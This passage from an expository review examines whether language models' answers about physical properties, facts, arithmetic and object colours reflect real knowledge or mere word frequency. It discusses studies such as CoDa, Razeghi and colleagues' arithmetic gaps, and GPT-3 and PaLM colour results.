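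At their peak in each model's training, these three statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probability from word to word. The peak came early, when frequency had its strongest effect. The share then fell but stayed at 50% or more, even in the largest models. Common words also continued to get more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would justify. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the larger models come to use more complex cues late in training, when they also start to do better on standard tests.

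Even a figure of 98% would not show that a model lacks physical knowledge. The figure covers words of every kind, and much of the variation is probably between very common words like "the" and much rarer ones. The difference between "toaster" and "spoon" as an answer is small by comparison and could easily fall within the remaining 2%. The statistics also contain some facts, since a 5-gram table can record that "yellow" often follows "ripe bananas are usually". The study had the models continue ordinary sentences, so it did not measure how they answer questions.

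Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models give more probability to unlikely events than to impossible ones, which is closer to a test of physical knowledge. In one pair of sentences, a car is given a parking ticket by "the explorer" or by "the brake". Only the explorer could conceivably do this, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, where only the impossible word fitted the topic, every model tested did no better than chance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. On average, most models gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence more often than not.

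Here too, models did better when the possible word was more common and worse when the impossible word was, even after the analysis controlled for how well each word fitted the topic and how plausible people found the sentence. The test is narrow, with 154 English pairs for each comparison and 57 in Mandarin, and every impossible sentence gives a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can have. It also used only models with no training after pretraining, because it was meant to measure word prediction rather than the ability to answer questions. A model might well give "brake" the higher probability in the parking ticket sentence and still answer "no" when asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

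There is evidence that models do hold the relevant information. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues took pairs of sentences describing events that differ in how possible they are, and averaged the differences between a model's internal numerical states after it read each sentence. This gave them a direction along which they could place new sentences. Their starting pairs came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which compares how people and language models treat events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Baking a cake inside a freezer counts as impossible, and baking one inside a sigh as inconceivable. The four kinds of sentence are about equally frequent in text, so frequency is unlikely to explain the direction.

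In models with at least two billion parameters, this method separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did, including on misleading pairs from the same collection as the parking-ticket sentences. The models therefore encoded a distinction that their word probabilities often did not reflect. It is less certain that they use this distinction when answering questions, though Lepori and colleagues give preliminary evidence that changing a model's internal state along these directions changes its output.

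### When frequency hides knowledge

The aubergine example showed how a common word can outweigh what a model has learned. The same can happen with names, even when the prompt lists every option. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built versions of factual multiple-choice questions that kept the correct answer but made the wrong options either more or less popular than it, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when the wrong options were less popular and 58.7% when they were more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. The questions and correct answers were the same in both cases, so the drop cannot be explained by the models not knowing the answers.

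Abdallah and colleagues also had five smaller models answer without any options, and kept the questions that each model got right. When they offered the correct answer alongside three wrong options that were more popular, the models chose correctly only 52.0% of the time. In nearly all of the errors, the models chose a more popular option, but this means little because every wrong option was more popular. Popularity may not be the main cause of these errors, since Llama-3-8B's score over all the questions was 45.5% with more popular wrong options and 44.9% with less popular ones. The smaller models may instead have been bad at choosing among lettered options.

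Models can also get size comparisons wrong when they have the relevant knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures for things like river lengths and building heights than some much larger models, but did worse when asked directly which of two was greater. The larger models relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, though some of the written reasoning seemed to justify a choice the model had already made. The calculation with k and f counts a pair as unknown whenever a shortcut overrides a fact the model has learned, so the share k measures only the knowledge a model uses in its answers, which can be less than it has learned.

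## What a correlation between frequency and accuracy shows

A language model that relies on word statistics should do better on questions about common words than on questions about rare ones. Researchers can check this when the pretraining corpus is open. They count how often each question's key terms occur in the corpus, sort the questions by that count, and compare the model's accuracy on the questions with the most common terms and those with the rarest. Much higher accuracy on the questions with common terms looks like evidence that the model depends on its training text and lacks a skill that would apply to any word.

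Many studies have found that language models are more accurate about things that appear more often in their training text. This correlation does not by itself show that a model lacks physical knowledge, because a model that had learned real facts from its corpus would also be most accurate about the things people write about most.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Arithmetic suits this kind of test because the same method works for every number, so anyone who can multiply 24 by 18 can also multiply 23 by 18. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave both problems to GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. It correctly gave 432 for the first but gave 462 for the second, instead of 414. On average, across all the numbers that 24 and 23 were multiplied by, the model was more than 20 percentage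 points more accurate with 24, which is also the more common of the two in the Pile, its training corpus.

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J and two smaller models on eleven tasks. The models added and multiplied numbers below 100, sometimes with "#" in place of "plus" or "times", so that only the solved examples showed which operation to use. They also converted between units of time, such as hours to minutes. Each prompt contained zero to sixteen solved examples. For each question, the researchers counted how often a number occurs in the Pile, and how often it occurs within five words of the other number or of the correct answer.

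They summarised the results with a measure they call the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples, GPT-J answered 25.5% of the multiplication questions correctly. The accuracy gap between common and rare terms was 69.2 points when frequency was measured for single numbers, 83.9 for the two numbers together, and 87.0 for a number together with the answer. On addition it scored 80.6%, and the three gaps were smaller, at 29.2, 32.1 and 44.5 points. The gap could also be large on tasks the model did fairly well on. When GPT-J converted minutes to seconds after sixteen examples, it scored 58.4%, with a gap of 87.5 points between common and rare combinations of number and unit.

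A gap of 69.2 points means that GPT-J got at least 69% right on the most common tenth of numbers, since accuracy cannot fall below zero. Given its overall score of 25.5%, it averaged at most about 21% on the other nine tenths, so the overall score describes neither group well.

One possible explanation is that GPT-J had memorised some of the sums whole. To test this, Razeghi and colleagues removed the combinations of two numbers and an answer on which the model was more than 85% accurate. Accuracy on the rest was still strongly related to frequency. This is a rough check, because a high score on a sum doesn't show whether the model memorised it or calculated it.

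Razeghi and colleagues warn that factors other than frequency may be involved, and do not claim that it caused the gaps. One likely factor is the size of the numbers. People often write small numbers such as 2 and 10, which are also easy to multiply by. An earlier version of the paper, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), kept one of the two numbers at 50 or below, and GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication was 35.9%, compared with 25.5% in the later version. Some of the gap may therefore reflect easier problems. Comparing 23 with 24 avoids most of this issue because they are close in size, but they are only one pair.

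### Common and rare objects in pictures

Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 of them in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Ten were versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and the rest generate images from a description. The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, most of them objects, appear in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. An example counted only if the caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. Requiring both was sensible because the caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection.

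Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, b. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds ten points, the next ten points require another 9,000 pictures. The published lines show averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so individual concepts can lie well above or below them.

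To test whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with frequency. They found the same trend in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, whose mix of concepts differed from the web's. If different things were common in the synthetic data, this result also makes it less likely that the trend arises simply because common things are easier to recognise.

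They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A test with fewer categories should be easier, although some of the rare ones may be unusually hard to tell apart, such as the tropical kingbird and its close relatives. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

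These results are weak evidence of a shortcut. A model can't work out what an ocarina looks like from a general rule, so it has to learn this from pictures or descriptions. A model trained on more of them should recognise ocarinas better, and the same would be true of a person who had seen more of them.

### Frequency and the way models store facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked inside models for traces of frequency. When a model completes the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", it starts with an internal state for Miles Davis and ends with one that produces the word "trumpet". For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula approximates this step for nearly every musician:

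o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the list of numbers that represents the musician inside the model, o is the list from which the model predicts the instrument, and W and b are the same for all musicians. To check that the formula captures something the model uses, researchers use it to edit s for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. Causality is the share of such edits that work.

Merullo and colleagues measured causality for 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive, in GPT-J and two OLMo models. In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often a fact's subject and object occur together in the training text, at 0.66 with the count of the subject alone (the country), and at 0.59 with the count of the object alone (the capital). Average causality passed 0.9 for kinds of fact whose subject and object had occurred together about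 2,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 4,400 times in the 1-billion-parameter one, regardless of the stage of training. These are averages over each kind of fact, so they do not show how often a model must read a single fact, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet, for causality to be that high.

A preference for common words cannot explain these results, because the formula has to give different instruments for different musicians. Frequent pairing seems to have helped the models store the facts in a more orderly way. A correlation between frequency and accuracy can therefore mean that a model has learned something well.

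But frequent pairing is not always necessary for accuracy. When given five examples, the larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. Causality was only 44%, so the model presumably produced most of these answers in some way that the linear formula does not capture.

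### When accuracy does not depend on frequency

Razeghi and colleagues warn that even a performance gap of zero would probably not be enough to show reasoning. In their own results, the gap between common and rare combinations of number and unit was zero in two very different cases. GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly after sixteen examples, but without examples it converted minutes to seconds correctly only once in 79 attempts.

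The second explanation may apply to an early study of physical knowledge. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested whether models can connect what people do with an object to what the object is like. A reader of "She plugged in her robot" infers that the robot uses electricity, although people rarely write such inferences down. Annotators looked at photographs of everyday objects and recorded three things people do with each object and which of 50 properties it has. BERT and three other systems were trained on part of these data, then judged which actions go with which properties for kinds of object outside that training set.

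BERT did best, but its scores were low. Forbes and colleagues used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model accepts wrong combinations or misses right ones. Averaged over actions, BERT scored 0.36 and a human expert 0.65. Averaged over properties, BERT scored 0.25 and the expert 0.67, while random guessing scored 0.26. With all the judgements pooled, BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40, so the size of the human advantage depends on how the scores are averaged. The expert also answered only 50 items. BERT's pooled score was much higher, 0.88, when it had to connect an object directly with an action.

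Forbes and colleagues then compared BERT's score for each action and property with the word's frequency in Google Web 1T, a set of counts from about a trillion words of web text. They found no correlation, which they took to suggest that such models were fundamentally limited in physical reasoning and that only new designs, not more data, would overcome the limit.

That conclusion goes too far. BERT's average score across properties was no better than guessing, so it had little success that word frequency could have affected. The study also compared words within one model, which is a poor guide to how training the whole model on more text would affect it. Later models trained on far more text do much better on physical questions, as GPT-4.1's 84% accuracy on mass comparisons suggests, though that was a different test.

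Models usually get grammar right, and word frequency still makes almost no difference to how well they do. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested three models on pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk". It used ten types of sentence, including harder ones such as "The cat next to the boys jumps", and measured how strongly each model preferred the grammatical version for each of several hundred nouns. The models did consistently better with some nouns than with others, but a noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation, even though the most common nouns were more than ten thousand times as frequent as the rarest.

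A further experiment suggests why. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and BERT five sentences containing an invented noun, "wug". When the sentences were of the more useful kinds, the models then handled the noun's grammar about as well as that of real nouns. If five examples are enough, a model that has seen a noun a hundred times needs no more. This explanation is incomplete, because they also found that the models handled many very common nouns poorly. But it does show why the way models learn grammar is a poor guide to how they learn physical properties, since "anvil" takes the same verb forms as thousands of other nouns, while an anvil's weight is a separate fact.

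Yu and colleagues counted nouns, but many of these tests require the model to choose the right form of a verb. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained versions of BERT to isolate the effect of verb frequency and found that BERT's behaviour is consistent with a system that generally applies the agreement rule but has difficulty overriding strong biases from its training text. Accuracy can therefore depend on verb frequency even when it does not vary with noun frequency. In *Lexical Popularity* (2026), Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli changed the words in test items and also found that models depend on overlap with their training text in tests of grammar, though less than in other tests.

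### Reasons for a frequency effect

Inferring a lack of understanding from a frequency effect assumes that a model with real understanding would be equally accurate on common and rare items. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, as long as the sums are equally hard. It is much less plausible for physical properties, where no general method exists and a model has to learn about each object separately.

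Difficulty is a problem for the argument even where a general method exists. One way to allow for it is to check whether people find the same questions hard. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) did this with French quiz questions marked as beginner, confirmed or expert. The models averaged 60% accuracy on the beginner questions and 48% on the expert ones. But on the six topics hardest for the models, their accuracy was close to chance at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder. The paper's suggested explanation is that the training data contained little about those topics. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models had more trouble than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers have no Wikipedia entry.

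These comparisons suggest that a lack of relevant text lowers models' accuracy more than the ordinary difficulty of the questions would predict. They can't fully separate the effect of scarce text from that of difficulty, because people also learn more about things they come across often. A question about a rare instrument may be hard for people and models for much the same reason.

More relevant text also gives a model more to learn from, which is a legitimate reason for it to be more accurate. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the study reports that the relationship is causal as well as correlational. If a model can say which of two instruments is heavier because it has read many accounts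 of people moving pianos, it has learned about pianos, and it would be odd to count this against it.

A single word's count is also a poor measure of how much relevant text a model was trained on. Razeghi and colleagues point out that even the rarest numbers they tested occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model must have been familiar with them. But most mentions of 23 are dates, ages or page numbers, which don't help a model learn to multiply it by 18. Word counts also miss relevant text that uses a synonym, such as "couch" for "sofa".

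Word counts can also reflect the subject matter of a whole corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models on different corpora and measured how well the word frequencies in each corpus match those in a test. Their measure is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is a word's share of the test, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the test. A lower value means a closer match. Corpora with a closer match produced more accurate models on all ten tests. One was PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, on which an older web corpus called C4 beat two newer ones with a better reputation for quality.

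Kim and colleagues call this relationship between corpora an association because the corpora also differ in genre and filtering. (They later trained models on text selected for a closer match.) A corpus that uses the same words as PIQA probably contains more advice about cooking, cleaning and repairs. Such text would both make PIQA's wording more familiar to a model and teach it how things behave, and we cannot separate these effects by counting words.

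The direction of the effect can depend on how the answers are scored. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured models' knowledge of 600 people, places and other things, which it sorted into three groups by popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall (the share of the known facts that the model gave) rose from 34% in the least popular group to 47% in the most popular, while precision (the share of the model's statements that were correct) fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose.

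### A preference for the frequent answer

Being more accurate on common items is different from favouring common answers. Merullo and colleagues left out facts about which continent a landmark is on because the answer was Antarctica in 74% of cases, so a model could score well just by favouring that word. Favouring common answers is a much stronger sign of a confound than a gap in accuracy between common and rare items, because it predicts which mistakes the model will make.

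The table shows how the two can differ in a test where a model must pick the heavier of two objects. Half of the pairs have two common names and half have two rare names. The heavier object has the more frequent name in 90% of the common pairs and 60% of the rare ones. The first imaginary model has learned the answer to 80% of the common pairs and 20% of the rare ones, and picks at random on the rest.

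| Imaginary model | Common pairs, all | Rare pairs, all | Common, agreeing | Common, conflicting | Rare, agreeing | Rare, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more about common objects | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Always picks the more frequent name | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two models have the same gap of 30 points between common and rare pairs, but only the second is biased towards frequent names. The third has no gap, but it also has no physical knowledge. Agreeing and conflicting pairs reveal the difference if accuracy on them is compared separately for common and rare names. If the two groups were combined, the first model would score 78% on agreeing pairs and 66% on conflicting ones, and would wrongly appear to favour frequent names, because more of the agreeing pairs involve common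 objects, on which it is more accurate.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, looked for such a preference in real models. One of their questions is whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area of France, but the training corpus of the OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so choosing the more frequent name often gives the right answer, but it gives the wrong one for France and Brazil.

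To separate the possible reasons for a model's choice, they fitted a statistical model of the form

P(model chooses A) = σ(b₀ + b₁ log(count of A / count of B) + b₂ log(area of A / area of B)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A positive b₁ means that the model favours the more frequent name even after the formula has allowed for area. A positive b₂ means that its choices follow the true areas, and b₀ captures a preference for the country named first or last. Chan and colleagues judged the importance of each part by how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices without it.

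The test covered nine kinds of comparison, each with one question about the larger value and one about the smaller. At the earliest available stage of training, frequency was the best predictor of OLMo-2 32B's choices on 15 of the 18 questions. OLMo-2 32B is the largest model in its family. The 15 included eight of the nine questions about the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Partial knowledge of the right answers would not make the model prefer the more frequent name on those questions, so this result is better evidence of reliance on frequency than any performance gap.

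The preference later stopped being dominant in the two larger models. On country areas, the true values became the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices after about 400 billion tokens of training, and of the 13-billion-parameter model's choices after about a trillion. The two smaller models never reached that stage and mostly chose by position. In much smaller models that Chan and colleagues trained themselves, the preference weakened as the models learned the task, but even late in training they were more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

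## Colour: where text and the world disagree

To separate frequency from knowledge, researchers need questions on which the two lead to different answers. Comparisons of country areas supply only some of these, because the names of large countries tend to appear often in text. Colour supplies many more because of reporting bias, which means that the colour words next to an object's name are often unusual for that object, as in "green banana". A model that relies on how often words appear together will call bananas green, while one that has learned what they look like will call them yellow.

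Colour questions are also easy to mark. English has eleven basic colour words, so every question can have the same short list of answers, and anyone who has seen a carrot can say what colour it is.

### CoDa

Paik and colleagues built CoDa to study this conflict. They took object names from a collection of labelled photographs and dropped transparent things such as windows, broad categories such as food, and any name that appears fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, which left 521 objects. Crowd workers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, black, white, grey and brown. Paik and colleagues converted each worker's ratings for an object into shares that add up to one, then averaged them across workers. For carrots, orange has a share of about 0.80 and brown about 0.02.

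Every batch of 25 objects included spinach as a hidden check for careless workers, and a batch was rejected unless green received more than half of spinach's total across all colours. All the workers lived in the United States, where carrots vary less in colour than in some Asian countries.

A clustering program sorted the objects into three groups by how widely their ratings spread across colours, regardless of which colours those were. The "single" group has 198 objects with one typical colour, such as lemons, whose ratings are 73% yellow. The "multi" group has 208 objects with two to four typical colours, such as apples and wine. The "any" group has the other 115, such as shirts and cars, which come in almost any colour.

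If people leave out obvious colours, they should mention colour least often for the single group. Paik and colleagues found this in the Google Books counts. On average, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of a single-group object, compared with 9.7% for the multi group and 20.3% for the any group. The percentages for Wikipedia were lower but in the same order.

The count-only baseline for CoDa picks the colour word that most often comes before the object's name. With the Google Books counts, it is right for 36.3% of all objects and 43.9% of the single group, the objects with only one typical colour. Guessing would be right for 9%. The counts therefore contain some information about colour, but they give the wrong answer for more than half of the single group.

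### Two ways of scoring

Accuracy on CoDa is the share of objects for which a model's top colour is also people's top colour. Researchers also compare the full rankings of the eleven colours, usually with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of colours, and d is the difference between a colour's positions in the two rankings. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Results on CoDa are usually the average ρ over objects, multiplied by 100.

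The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose people rank yellow first and green second for bananas, and a model swaps these two but ranks the other nine colours the same way. Two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/1320 = 0.99. The correlation is almost perfect even though the model gets the colour of bananas wrong. Much of a correlation depends on the order of colours that an object hardly ever has, such as whether blue bananas are rarer than pink ones.

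### Small models follow the counts

Paik and colleagues tested fourteen text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The models supplied the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are", and for each object the researchers kept the wording that worked best. They averaged the results of the best model from each family. The models' rankings correlated at 40 to 43 with people's ratings, depending on the group, and at 63 with the Google Books counts in all three groups. These figures average Spearman's ρ with a similar measure, Kendall's τ. Paik and colleagues concluded that the models had picked up reporting bias from their training text, and that learning from text alone limits how well a model can understand language.

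A 20-point difference is substantial, but it does not show that the models learned each object's colours from phrases like "green banana". Words like "black" and "white" are common before many kinds of object, so they probably rank high in the counts for most objects in CoDa. A model that favours common colour words would partly match those counts without having learned anything about the objects. Comparing a model's colour ranking for lemons with the counts for an unrelated object would help test this. If the correlation stayed near 63, the match would have little to do with lemons.

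For single-group objects, the fourteen models' average correlation with people was about 5 points lower than that of the counts, so on the whole the models amplified the bias. But the larger RoBERTa reached a Spearman correlation of 47.8 on these objects, compared with 41.7 for the counts. Its accuracy, 42.9%, was about the same as that of the counts.

Filling in sentences may not reveal everything a model has learned, so Paik and colleagues trained a small neural network to read colours from each model's internal states. They trained it on 311 of the objects and tested it on others. The correlation with people rose to about 54 for GPT-2 and 55 for RoBERTa, and reached 64 for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The text-only models may have encoded more about colour than their answers showed, but the small network could also have raised the scores by learning which colours are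 common among everyday objects.

### Shape, material and size

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to other visible properties. Its dataset, ViComTe, contains pairs such as "egg" with "oval" and "sofa" with "cloth", as well as comparisons of size. Most of the answers come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and their attributes.

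Labels on photographs are also text, so they could have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues checked the colour labels against CoDa and found a correlation of 64.3, compared with 33.4 for colours from Wikipedia sentences. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent label matched people's top colour 80.2% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the most frequent colour in Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, the top colour for penguins is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. The photograph labels also have errors. Their top colour for a mouse is black because most of the mice in the photographs are computer mice, whereas CoDa's raters were probably thinking of the animal.

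Zhang and colleagues mainly compared BERT with Oscar, a model based on BERT that also learned from images. Both models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the smaller version of BERT was right about shape 6.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among twelve shapes. After the researchers used training examples to tune the prompt, it was right 76.1% of the time. The 6.7% score was clearly a poor measure of what BERT had learned about shapes, but the 76.1% score may be too generous, since tuning can also teach a model which shapes are common answers.

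With tuned prompts, Oscar was right about colour 67.9% of the time and BERT 47.4%. The difference was about as large for material, at 66.2% against 45.2%, but only five points for shape. Training on images made almost no difference for size. With ordinary prompts, which worked better for this task, BERT scored 80.0% on sentences with "larger" and Oscar 79.5%. Images may help less with size because a spoon can fill as much of a photograph as a house.

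Some of Oscar's advantage could come from training on captions, which describe visible things more than most text does. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of BERT from scratch on captions alone. It matched people's colour ratings better than ordinary BERT did, but not as well as Oscar, so both the captions and the images seem to have helped.

Zhang and colleagues also found that larger versions of the models were not consistently better, and concluded that training data is the key to this kind of knowledge. But their larger BERT has only about three times as many parameters as the smaller one, so the comparison could not show what would happen in a model a thousand times larger.

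### Larger models follow people

Liu and colleagues tested models of that size on CoDa, using several versions of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", changing only the name of the object, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the eleven colour words. In some runs, one or five solved examples preceded the prompt.

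The table shows the results with five examples. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates, because OpenAI did not publish them. The correlations are for all 521 objects.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, single group | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3% | 43.9% | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 25.4 | 42.2 |
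| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 32.3% | 37.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 53.5% | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 66.2 | 60.1 |

The two smallest GPT-3 models did worse than the counts, and the largest models did far better. The improvement was greatest for objects with one typical colour, where reporting bias should cause the most errors. The counts give the right answer for about 87 of the 198 objects in this group, and the largest GPT-3 did so for about 163. It must therefore have been right on at least 76 objects for which the most frequent colour word is wrong, and copying that word cannot explain those answers.

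As PaLM grew, its correlation with people's ratings rose by almost 14 points, while its correlation with the counts fell by only 2 points. The counts correlate with people's ratings at 44.2, so a model that ranked colours exactly as people do would also correlate with the counts at 44.2. The largest PaLM correlates with the counts at 60.1, so its rankings still share something with them that accurate knowledge of colour would not produce, perhaps a general preference for common colour words.

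If anything, these comparisons understate the difference between small and large models, because Paik and colleagues kept the best wording for each object. This gave the larger RoBERTa an overall accuracy of 37.6%. With the single wording that Liu and colleagues used, it scored 7.3%, or 15.4% with five examples. Many of the large models' remaining errors are also debatable. Liu and colleagues looked at ten randomly chosen PaLM errors on single-group objects. PaLM had answered "yellow" for mangoes where CoDa has orange, and "black" for scorpions where CoDa has brown. Only one answer, that picnic baskets are red, was clearly wrong.

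The largest GPT-3 could not have memorised CoDa's answers, because its training data ended in June 2021 and the dataset came out that October.

### What the examples and the wording change

Without solved examples, the largest PaLM was right 42.6% of the time, and its rankings were closer to word counts (66.3) than to people's rankings (46.0). One example raised its accuracy to 63.9%. A single example cannot teach a model the colours of 520 other objects, so PaLM must have learned most of them in pretraining. The example probably showed that the question was about an object's usual colour. If researchers had tested PaLM only without examples, they would have concluded that even a model with 540 billion parameters mainly follows word counts.

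Liu and colleagues also changed one word of the prompt for the largest GPT-3, again without examples. The model gave an object's typical colour 55.5% of the time after "most", 27.3% after "some", 22.5% after "few" and 14.0% after "no". The count for "green banana" is the same whichever of these words comes first, so a model using only such counts would give the same answer every time. GPT-3 evidently distinguished the colour of most bananas from a colour that a few might have.

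Awkward wording might explain part of the drop, since few people would write "It is known that no bananas have the color". It is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-3 still scored 43.4% on an ungrammatical prompt that began "Common sense most bananas color".

### What counts of short phrases miss

The counts on CoDa miss longer passages that state an object's typical colour, and Liu and colleagues point out that large models may be better at memorising such passages. A model could then outperform the counts by recalling text that resembles the question rather than by reasoning. The counts also come from Google Books, not from the models' training data. Liu and colleagues doubt that this difference could explain scores above 80% on single-colour objects, but they did not have the training data to check.

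These objections concern how the models learned the colours. A model that answers "yellow" because its training text included "ripe bananas are yellow" has learned a true fact about bananas and avoided the error that the more frequent phrase would produce. The results therefore count against the claim that large models just repeat the most common pairing of words, but they do not show that the models inferred colours that nobody had written down. To test that, researchers could search an open training corpus for sentences that state an object's usual colour, then measure the model's accuracy on objects for which they find none.

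CoDa also tests only whether a model matches objects to colour words. It does not test whether the model treats scarlet as a kind of red, or more generally whether its internal representations of colour words reflect how similar the colours look.

### Frequency gaps in newer models

Frequency still helps to predict which colours newer models prefer. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this while investigating Patchscopes, a method for finding out what a model's internal state contains by having the model describe it. In their example, a model reads "Here is a purple broccoli". The researchers then substitute its internal state for "broccoli" for the x in the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The model should answer "purple" if it uses the first sentence, but it often answers "green".

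Gong and colleagues collected 1,146 nouns and found the two colours that occur most often with each one in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's Llama models. They then asked four models with one to eight billion parameters to choose between the two colours without any context, giving the colours in both orders. They classed a model as biased on a noun if it chose the more frequent colour both times. Llama 2 was biased on 166 nouns (14%) and Qwen3 on 516 (45%).

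They related this preference to the counts with a logistic regression:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b × gap

Here p is the probability that the model is biased on a noun, and the gap is the difference between the two colours' counts, measured in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds of bias by e^b, the odds ratio, which ranged from 5.7 to 9.3 across the four models.

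These odds ratios are large, but the gap is a poor predictor of whether a model is biased on any single noun. If one biased and one unbiased noun are picked at random, the biased noun has the larger gap only 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Both results can hold if a few nouns have enormous gaps, as is likely with word counts, because one standard deviation is then much larger than the difference between most nouns.

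Gong and colleagues call their analysis causal, but they did not change the counts in any training data. They also did not check which colour was correct. Green is both the most frequent colour word for broccoli and its actual colour, so their analysis would count a model with accurate knowledge as biased. The regression shows that frequency and preference are correlated, as they would be if models learned more reliably about objects whose colour people mention often.

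Gong and colleagues found that when a model consistently favoured the more frequent colour, its explanations matched the colour in the first sentence about 19% less often on average. To correct this, they subtracted a multiple of the scores the model gave each word when the question contained the plain noun. This resembles dividing out the prior, as Holtzman and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. With Llama 3, the correction raised the share of answers that matched the first sentence from 23% to as much as 56%. A strong association can therefore prevent a model from reporting information in its input, even when the association is correct.

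### Captions and images

Image captions also tend to leave out obvious colours, so training on captioned images may not avoid the problem. In *Is BERT Blind?*, Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023) searched more than two billion English captions in LAION for colour words directly before an object's name. The most common was "green" for bananas, "red" for soil, and "black" for both cherries and swans.

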